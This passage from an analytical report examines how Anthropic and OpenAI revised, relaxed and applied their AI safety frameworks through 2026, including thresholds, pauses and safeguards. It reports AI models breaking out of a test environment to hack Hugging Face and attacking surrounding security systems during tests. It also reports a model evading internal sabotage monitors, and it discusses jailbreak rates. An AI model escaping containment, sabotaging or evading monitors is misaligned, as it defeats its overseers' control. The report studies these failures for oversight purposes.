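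But none of the four competitor changes followed a particular release by a rival. All four set out what a company might do if others behave badly, and Anthropic said it was acting in advance. The publication dates also do little to show what prompted the changes. OpenAI, for example, published its second framework the day after it launched GPT-4.1 and the day before it launched o3.

Revisions made when a model was near a threshold are better evidence, and Anthropic made two: the insider footnote of May 2025 and the removal of the entry-level researcher threshold on 24 February 2026. Two weeks before the removal, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. A revision that reflected learning from those results would more likely have kept or tightened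 the rule.

The burden of compliance explains the second case less well than the first. The threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and the affirmative case, much of which it was already writing in its sabotage risk reports. The harder requirement was security against state attackers, which applied at the next threshold up. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, stressed how much effort even ASL-3 had taken and thought that the highest level on RAND's scale was not yet possible for anyone. Finding out that a safeguard can't be built is a kind of learning as well as a burden, so that row of the table could reasonably be classified either way.

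### Two thresholds that are hard to code

CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, became broader in one respect and apparently narrower in another. In version 3.0 it covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026 the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, so the rule covers more disasters. But the model must now be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist, which seems harder than helping significantly. The net effect depends on which condition a real model would meet first.

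The AI research threshold is more important, and Anthropic has reworded it repeatedly. In February 2026 a model would cross it by compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which is a higher bar, because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computers and experiments. Version 3.4 has an example. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, then

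normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale

doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective scale.

In July Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI only keeps progress at its usual speed. This holds even if progress would have been half as fast without AI, which means AI has doubled the rate. Anthropic reasons that the threshold exists to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is no sign of that. The argument is sound within its limits, but in both clarifications Anthropic chose the reading that put it further from the threshold. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes since the previous report, not since the first policy.

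Anthropic's next announcement counts against the suspicion that it was moving the threshold to avoid reaching it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had suggested on 5 November that the company was already late in acknowledging that it had met the threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then.

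Under version 2.2, a model that could accelerate AI progress this dramatically would have needed at least security against theft by states. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to pursue its own security and monitoring projects, get an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions, and hold back if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are clearly safer. The version 2.2 requirement might not have applied yet, because it covered what an existing model could do and Anthropic's announcement was partly a forecast.

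## Whether openly announced relaxations can count as drift

Anthropic published its 2026 policy together with an account of what it had removed and why, which seems a strange way to drift. The objection runs as follows:

1. Drift is movement that the people involved do not notice.
2. AI developers announced their main relaxations, argued for them and took criticism for them in the press.
3. Those relaxations were therefore decisions, and the idea of drift doesn't apply to them.

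The biggest changes were indeed made publicly. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. OpenAI's April 2025 revision was also discussed publicly. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) found experts split the next day. Several praised the clearer risk categories. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company had been eroding its promises "little by little". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that companies might give a risk lower priority just as their models approached it.

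The claim that drift is unnoticed is weaker. Rasmussen explained migration by the pressures on people, not by their ignorance of each step. He asked separately whether the people who control a hazard have the right priorities (for example, whether managers will pay to maintain the defences) and whether they are aware of the safety constraints. A manager can fail on either. His map of shipping accidents includes developments that people in the industry could hardly have missed. In the depressed market of the 1980s, competition neutralised the underwriters and national administrations that might have restrained shipowners, and the owners gained influence over the societies that classify ships. He did think that people couldn't see the total picture from inside their own jobs.

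Dekker and Pruchnicki come closer to the objection, since they describe people who essentially don't recognise that risk is rising. But people can notice a change without recognising that it raises risk. Alaska Airlines, for example, knew that it had extended its greasing intervals.

### The step, the sum and the distance

Announcing a relaxation makes that step public, but people may still miss how far practice has moved in total since the beginning and how close it is to the boundary of safe operation.

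Suppose a company's board will approve any revision that gives up no more than a tenth of the current protection. After five such revisions, the company has

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

of its original protection. The board would have rejected a proposal to give up 41 percent at once, yet it approved every step knowingly and could have published the minutes. Real safeguards don't come in units like this, but the comparison with the previous version is realistic. Anthropic's August risk report, for instance, listed the policy changes since the last report.

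Outsiders have begun to consider the companies' successive changes together. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, had seven reviewers grade the companies for its July 2026 AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. Several reviewers share the institute's concerns, but the companies' published frameworks support this finding.

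Spoken assurances are harder to include in such a count. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Ruben Bloom, who says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Bloom says that when Anthropic abandoned this commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy became the reason to trust the company, and then "that too has caved". He is recalling private conversations, and Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic may never strictly have made the earlier promise. But a count that starts with the first written policy would leave out any such promise.

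It is less clear whether anyone inside the companies keeps track of these relaxations. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article in Obsolete, quotes a former OpenAI employee who found safety procedures "very siloed" and "could never really tell what we had promised", or whether the company had done it. This is one anonymous person's experience, but it fits Rasmussen's picture better than that of a company deliberately choosing its overall level of safety.

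A company's distance from the boundary of safe operation is the hardest thing to notice, because nobody knows what it is and so nobody can announce it. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and the rewrite was still under way, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework was public, but OpenAI had either misjudged how soon it would need a new one or started the work too late. The boundary of safe operation is harder to judge than the Critical level, because it isn't written down.

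### The Challenger waivers

The best-known case of normalization of deviance, in which NASA kept flying the space shuttle with eroding booster seals before the Challenger disaster, was also thoroughly documented. The records include the waivers that allowed the flights to continue. A manager has to acknowledge a rule to waive it, so a waiver is not simply an oversight.

In Vaughan's account, as Barkett and colleagues summarise it, the burden of proof gradually shifted to the people who wanted to wait. The night before Challenger's last flight, with freezing weather forecast, Morton Thiokol engineers argued against the launch in an emergency teleconference. They lost the argument, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off. Barkett and colleagues conclude that normalization operates through following rules, not breaking them.

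A written record of decisions, reasons and objections therefore doesn't rule out normalization. Anthropic's response to its late round of tests looks similar, though the stakes were much lower. Anthropic, too, dealt with a departure from the rule by changing the rule.

AI developers publish their changes, whereas NASA's deliberations about the seals were largely internal. Publication lets outsiders object, which does create pressure against drift. But OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026 both published their new rules on the day they took effect, so critics could only object afterwards. Even earlier objections can fail, as when the Thiokol engineers objected before the launch and it went ahead anyway.

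The comparison with Challenger is weakest on what people believed. The engineers and managers who authorised the launch believed it was safe. Vaughan contrasted them with the "amoral calculator", who knowingly violates a safety norm because the gains outweigh the losses. Anthropic doesn't fit either description well. It recommends safeguards that it won't commit to alone, which comes close to saying that the industry, itself included, is taking more risk than it should. Anthropic also justifies its position by pointing to competitors, which NASA's managers did not do when they defended the seals. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

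### Knowing concession to competition

"Knowing concession to competition" is a better description of what Anthropic did in February 2026. A developer makes such a concession when it still thinks a practice is riskier than it should be but adopts it because it believes its rivals have left it no better choice. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like" for policy and coordination. OpenAI planned for such a concession in its competitor clause.

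Rasmussen's theory allows openly announced relaxations to count as drift. Competitive pressure can move people who understand the danger as well as people who don't, which is why he asks about priorities separately from awareness. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Companies could all understand this cycle and still loosen their commitments because of it.

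A knowing concession can also exist alongside normalization. Anthropic can think that the industry's overall risk is too high and also that its own latest model is acceptably safe. Its position on the second judgement resembles NASA's. That judgement may be correct, but Anthropic's openness about the first is not evidence that it is.

People may also forget that they conceded anything. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the new policy, an Anthropic employee wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. The employee admitted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast". But a critic replying to the LessWrong copy of the post recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy might change as the company learned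 more, never that it depended on what other companies did.

Some written evidence supports the critic's side. Mowshowitz reproduces an old exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the complainant evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

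The text did always allow revision, as the employee says, but the original competitor clause covered only an extreme emergency. The word "always" therefore makes the 2026 change look more continuous with the original promise than it was. The baseline against which people judge later changes can shift in this way without anyone lying.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, but he gives it credit for saying so. He considers it more honest to break a commitment officially than to break it silently later or edit the policy just before a release. Rasmussen offers some support for this view. He thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than demanding a large margin, because a large margin tends to shrink unpredictably under pressure. But his argument depends on knowing where the boundary is, and Anthropic says its policy failed to produce the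 agreement it had hoped for about how dangerous models are.

### Edits missing from the change logs

The argument from publicity fails for changes that companies made without drawing attention to them. The best-documented case is OpenAI's testing of fine-tuned models. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to evaluate "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", without safeguards.

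In the 2025 version, the passage on evaluation mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what OpenAI might do "if the weights will be released". OpenAI doesn't release the weights of most of its models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed the change and wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He also said he was happy overall to see an update, which OpenAI had not strictly had to make.

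A comparison of the two documents confirms what Adler saw. OpenAI ended the new framework with a change log of twelve items. The one on testing methods says that the company now gives "more detail" on how it brings out a model's full abilities, without mentioning that a promise has become narrower. The log also has no entry for three other changes:

- OpenAI had promised to run its evaluations whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled. The new version has no such rule.
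- It had promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Now it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable ones are available.
- It had promised a continuous search for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. This is gone as a separate process, although OpenAI can still add new categories.

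Mowshowitz independently warned his readers not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

OpenAI probably wasn't trying to hide every embarrassing change, since the same log records that it stopped tracking persuasion, gave safety drills a lower priority and added the competitor clause. It also introduced the list with "key changes include", which doesn't imply that the list is complete. The company had a defensible reason for the narrower rule, because it now matches its tests to the access an attacker would have. An attacker who can't fine-tune a model can't use a fine-tuned version of it, though someone who stole the weights could. But OpenAI didn't give this reason in the log, so readers had no chance to dispute it. When Obsolete asked about shorter testing times that month, a spokesperson referred it to the new framework, which OpenAI had announced as having "stronger requirements".

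The change may have mattered less in practice than on paper. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* reports that only OpenAI had promised to test versions specialised for a task, and that there was limited evidence it had done so. The Financial Times' sources said much the same. If they were right, OpenAI was already falling short of its written rule before it relaxed it.

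OpenAI kept the narrower promise in at least one important case. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss model, it fine-tuned the model for harmful use to see whether it could reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, though the company had limited METR to suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days.

Anthropic's least publicized change was the removal, in March 2025, of its original promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. ASL-3 is the safety level it adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and ASL-4 is the next level up. Hubinger had cited the promise as proof that the policy imposed real constraints. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* brought the removal to wider attention when Opus 4 was released, and later added a clarification and a further response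 from Anthropic. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a place where few people would look. Its version-history page did not highlight the removal, but linked to a marked-up PDF that discussed it.

Whether Anthropic broke the original promise is a separate question. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article pointed out that Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without determining that the model required it, so the company may not technically have reached the level at which it had to keep the promise.

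In early 2025 Anthropic deleted its 2023 White House commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the deletion. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). This is weak evidence of a relaxation, since removing the text doesn't cancel the commitments, and other copies survive. But the deletion does make the commitments easier for customers and new employees to overlook.

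### Why the label matters for remedies

The table gives the best-fitting description of each main change. "Drift" means that a change looks like one of Rasmussen's small adaptations to cost or convenience. All of these descriptions are uncertain because nobody outside the companies saw the discussions.

| Change | Disclosure | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, 2026 | Announced, with reasons | Knowing concession |
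| OpenAI adds a competitor clause, 2025 | In the change log | Advance permission for a concession |
| Anthropic widens its competitor clause, 2024 | In the policy but not the change log | Advance permission for a concession, made quietly |
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion, 2025 | In the change log, with reasons | Open decision about scope |
| Anthropic tests every six months, not three, 2024 | Announced, with reasons | Drift |
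| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard, 2025 | In the change log, with reasons | Drift |
| Anthropic no longer promises to define ASL-4 in advance, 2025 | In a linked PDF | Drift |
| OpenAI narrows its fine-tuning tests, 2025 | In the framework but not the change log | Drift |
| Anthropic deletes the White House pledges from its website, 2025 | None | Promise still in force but harder to find |

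Two of the four cases of drift came with public reasons, so an openly announced relaxation can still be drift. The largest relaxation, however, is not a good example of drift, because Anthropic knew what it was giving up and said so.

Rasmussen's preferred remedy, making the boundary visible, should help with drift. Developers could publish a complete comparison with every new version, measure each change against the first version as well as the previous one, and make someone responsible for the cumulative change. This would take few resources, and a developer could do it alone.

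It would do much less about a knowing concession, because the developer already sees the problem and thinks that acting alone would be useless or harmful. A rule that also binds its rivals, or a reliable way of checking what they do, might change its decision. If lawmakers treat the end of the pause commitment as drift, they may demand more reports from a company that has already explained itself at length. If they instead treat drift as a knowing concession, they may hold every developer to the same safeguards. That would remove the excuse of competition, but each company would still save money by testing a little less often.

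Open decisions about scope need something different, which is a chance for debate before they take effect. Experts disagreed about whether persuasion belonged in OpenAI's framework, and one safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that the terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with it. OpenAI could have allowed that debate to happen earlier by publishing a draft of the change.

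## Higher safeguard levels and slowed development when thresholds were reached

While OpenAI and Anthropic were weakening some of their written promises, they were also putting stronger protections on their models, and in 2026 both companies delayed their own work for safety reasons. This is the best evidence against drift, because stronger protections take time and money, which a drifting company would be expected to save. How much each case counts depends partly on why the company acted. Outsiders can rely more on a company that acts because its framework requires it than on one that acts after a scare or because its chief executive chooses to.

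### Anthropic's first use of ASL-3

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but its policy required them unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. The step was therefore less voluntary than Anthropic's description of it as "precautionary and provisional" suggests.

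Under the old standard, ASL-2, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and defended their weights against opportunistic thieves. For ASL-3, it added classifiers that run in real time and more powerful ones that search past conversations for jailbreaks. It also limited the traffic leaving its systems, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). This makes a model's weights harder to steal because they are a very large file, which takes a long time to copy over a slow connection.

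Anthropic says in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that its previous model didn't need ASL-3, but that it started the work early because it expected that one of its next models might. A framework is supposed to help in this way, by giving engineers a reason to build a safeguard before a release depends on it. Anthropic didn't publish what the work cost. It followed the letter of its policy, although it had narrowed the security standard eight days before activating ASL-3.

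### OpenAI's first High ratings

OpenAI responded similarly in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, it outlined plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security, and in July it gave its first High rating to ChatGPT agent. By February 2026 OpenAI was treating its recent models as High in biology and applying the same safeguards to each, so most of the work came with the first model to cross the threshold.

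OpenAI took longer to treat a model as High in cybersecurity. In November 2025 it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be very capable but below High, and expected its models to keep improving rapidly. It reached the same verdict on its next coding model in the *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*. On 5 February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

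Because of the rating, OpenAI restricted access to the model but didn't delay its launch. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use it immediately for ordinary programming. OpenAI held back full API access, which would have let customers run the model automatically at scale, and allowed only vetted professionals to use it for the riskiest security work. In doing so, it gave up some early sales to software developers.

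Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its framework required, and had therefore broken California's AI safety law, which also forbids misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026). The safeguards in question protect against misalignment, in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety work or hides what it can do. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, a model with High cyber capability needs these safeguards only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a task such as a whole cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI also conceded to Fortune that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

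The framework's wording favours the Midas Project. OpenAI's table of thresholds lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, in an explanation of how a model might escape the company's controls. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a safeguard is unnecessary where the risk it addresses is absent. But it would then need to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, which, according to the framework, OpenAI was still learning to measure. OpenAI was also promoting the model for "long-running tasks".

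OpenAI first explained its reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. A company that interprets an unclear rule when it wants to release a product will usually find that the rule permits the release, and this case is a more convincing example of drift than most of the openly announced revisions. The question came up again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards.

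### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, its best model, from general sale for about two months, although its framework didn't require this. The company had removed cyberattacks from the framework's list of risks two months before that decision, so the model had no cyber threshold to cross. This was Anthropic's most cautious step on hacking, but a critic who read only the framework would have concluded that the company had stopped worrying about the subject.

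In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* said that the cautious rollout was justified, but that someone had apparently bypassed the guardrails soon after the release. If so, the two months gave defenders a head start, but the safeguards meant to take over afterwards were weaker than Anthropic had hoped.

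### What OpenAI paused before releasing Astra

The Astra case is the most important because OpenAI slowed a model's development as well as its release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stops some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses work on the model that doesn't meet new security rules |
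| 18 August | OpenAI reports that smaller training runs have resumed but its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra is at the Critical level and that its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face breach, not a result of the framework. By 30 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said that the breach forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That was at least eight days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI has since confirmed that the pause followed the incident and covered some of Astra's training, even though Astra had played no part in the hacking.

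The pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could resume.

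The threshold led to additional safeguards on 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, encryption and other protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent, including in training. Internal work on Astra had to stop until it met the new rules. Eleven days later, a significant number of tasks were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new environments first. OpenAI told the White House that it would delay Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

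The large run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so the delay slowed those versions more than Astra itself.

By September OpenAI had better evidence of what Astra could do. The model had scored 100 percent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in the model's training data, so it assembled 20 more recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took effect when someone opened a web page file in a well-protected browser, escaping the browser's sandbox and running commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

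### Whether OpenAI had to halt

At this level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI didn't halt all development of Astra. Some training and evaluation continued throughout August, and the company released the model 27 days after first raising the alarm.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The rule on halting development applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI didn't say that Astra had done so until 1 September. Another passage requires additional safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level, but it doesn't mention a halt. On this reading, OpenAI had to add safeguards for Astra in August, which it did, and by the time the rule on halting applied, it had worked out which safeguards would satisfy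 that rule.

Two things weaken the defence. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule out that level, and in August it applied its strictest security to Astra for the same reason. It acted on uncertainty when choosing safeguards, but not when deciding whether to stop. It also restarted its largest run, for later versions of Astra, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. This complied with the rule only if the new standard was ready by 28 August.

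Public documents don't establish whether OpenAI complied with the letter of the rule by specifying a standard first and then meeting it. OpenAI described many of the measures it had taken and said it had set higher bars for safety and security, but a list of measures doesn't show that the standard came first. The framework uses the word "specified", not "published", so OpenAI may have had an internal document that satisfied the rule. It may also have based the standard on what it had already managed to build. In either case, OpenAI did much of what the rule was meant to achieve.

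### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI said that the new security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The monitoring system checks signals from inside the model as it produces each piece of text, then passes anything worrying to automated investigators that need more computing power. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

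OpenAI also expected the launch safeguards to cause customers more friction than it ultimately intended, including by interrupting legitimate work unrelated to security. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

The length of the delay is harder to establish, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date for Astra before it announced the slowdown. The company may also recover some of the expense. In August it proposed that California expand its requirements, and Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that competitors might find such safeguards harder to afford than OpenAI does. A developer can therefore sometimes gain from tightening its safeguards, though that doesn't make them any weaker. Rasmussen's model of constant cost pressure leaves out such gains.

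The timing counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company was holding back training and adding safeguards in the same weeks that Anthropic was preparing its own major release. The drift hypothesis predicts that a company will give up safeguards when a rival is about to make a major release. But the first and broadest stop followed a public embarrassment, and the memory of a recent accident is one of the pressures against drift that tend to fade.

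### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay and several other steps as voluntary first moves toward the laws he wants. Amodei said that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

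The delay was a real sacrifice for Anthropic. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety projects. Anthropic had also been publicly listed for less than two weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), and new shareholders don't usually welcome product delays. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

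In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that transferring staff was a sacrifice in itself, and a third expected that an employee would expose a fake pause. Nobody outside the company can currently check whether the pause is real. Anthropic hasn't published the standard of security and alignment that the next model has to meet, so it could resume pretraining in January without outsiders knowing what had improved.

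The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time the delay would buy the world. Its model gave a median of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, who thinks this is slightly too low. That is at most 7 percent of a six-week delay:

3 days ÷ 42 days ≈ 0.07.

The figure is so small largely because Anthropic's researchers keep finding better methods while they wait. The later run can use these methods, so it recovers most of the lost progress.

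Lifland's estimate is a fair measure of how much the delay slows AI down, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to have better security and alignment when training starts. If an attacker would have stolen the weights under December's security but can't under January's, the six-week delay will have been worth far more than three days of general delay. The estimate doesn't measure that benefit, and there is no public evidence on it.

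Another of Amodei's announcements may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities for the first 14 days after training it. This wait is shorter than six weeks, but it applies to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic keeps it up while AI is speeding up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Under Lifland's model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

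Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found a 14-day wait per model generation almost too short to discuss. He had earlier compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. He now thought 85 was closer. The waits would total 84 days if the point he fears is six generations away, an assumption he considers optimistic. Amodei considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

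In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that companies were still making ad hoc decisions and the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". The slowdowns of 2026 were mostly ad hoc. Anthropic acted on its own judgement in April and November, and OpenAI stopped its training in July because of an incident. Only the additional restrictions on Astra in August clearly came from a written threshold.

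### Uncertainty that didn't raise the safeguards

Anthropic handled uncertainty about its models' AI research capabilities differently from uncertainty about their weapons capabilities. When it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a weapons threshold, it applied ASL-3 safeguards. In February 2026 it had similar trouble ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but it determined that the model hadn't crossed it.

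Anthropic did take a partial precaution. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, so that it would not have to depend entirely on these judgements. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its decision. For readers worried about that model, this analysis matters more than the formal finding. But a framework attaches consequences to findings, and it is weaker if a company can carry out the convenient consequences and postpone the finding.

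OpenAI's ratings of its coding models are less suspicious. It rated the first two below High in cybersecurity. Only about three months after the first rating, it rated the third model High without conclusive proof that the model had reached that level. A company determined to avoid the High rating could have delayed it longer.

### Whether safeguards kept up with capability

OpenAI's models went from their first High rating in cybersecurity to Critical in less than seven months. Its safeguards improved a great deal over the same period. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by almost four-fifths:

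Sol: 100 − 59 = 41 percent

Astra: 100 − 91.5 = 8.5 percent.

Roughly one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, though OpenAI has classifiers as a further safeguard. Each failure may also do more harm now, because Astra can build attacks that Sol could not. If a successful jailbreak had become ten times as dangerous, a fivefold improvement in refusals would still leave the public worse off, and nobody has measured how that danger has changed.

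The results on the model's own conduct are better. OpenAI took the hardest hacking tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and tested whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Sol tried to in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In the replay of 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra was both more capable and better behaved than Sol, so capability doesn't always advance faster than safety.

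Monitoring, by contrast, weakened. OpenAI names monitoring, alignment and security as the three safeguards it relies on, and it was spending heavily on reading models' written reasoning just as that reasoning became harder to monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to commit certain kinds of sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the internal monitors. Monitoring can become less effective as models grow more capable, even if no one at the company relaxes it.

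Amodei thinks that safety work in general has been falling behind. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety work was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities to give it "time to keep up". He has reasons to want his rivals to slow down, but he was describing his own company too, and this is awkward for the head of an AI developer to admit shortly before selling shares to the public.

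Safeguards also didn't cover everywhere they were needed. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested the protections on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented it. But the models had been running inside the company, where monitoring covered the work OpenAI considered riskiest but not every run where a model could use tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol.

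## External testers, auditors and legal duties

Outsiders had little chance of noticing that gap in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Until recently, most external testers tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before anyone plans to release it, for example by tampering with its successor. Whether the company catches this depends partly on its monitors and procedures, which testers can't examine by questioning a finished model.

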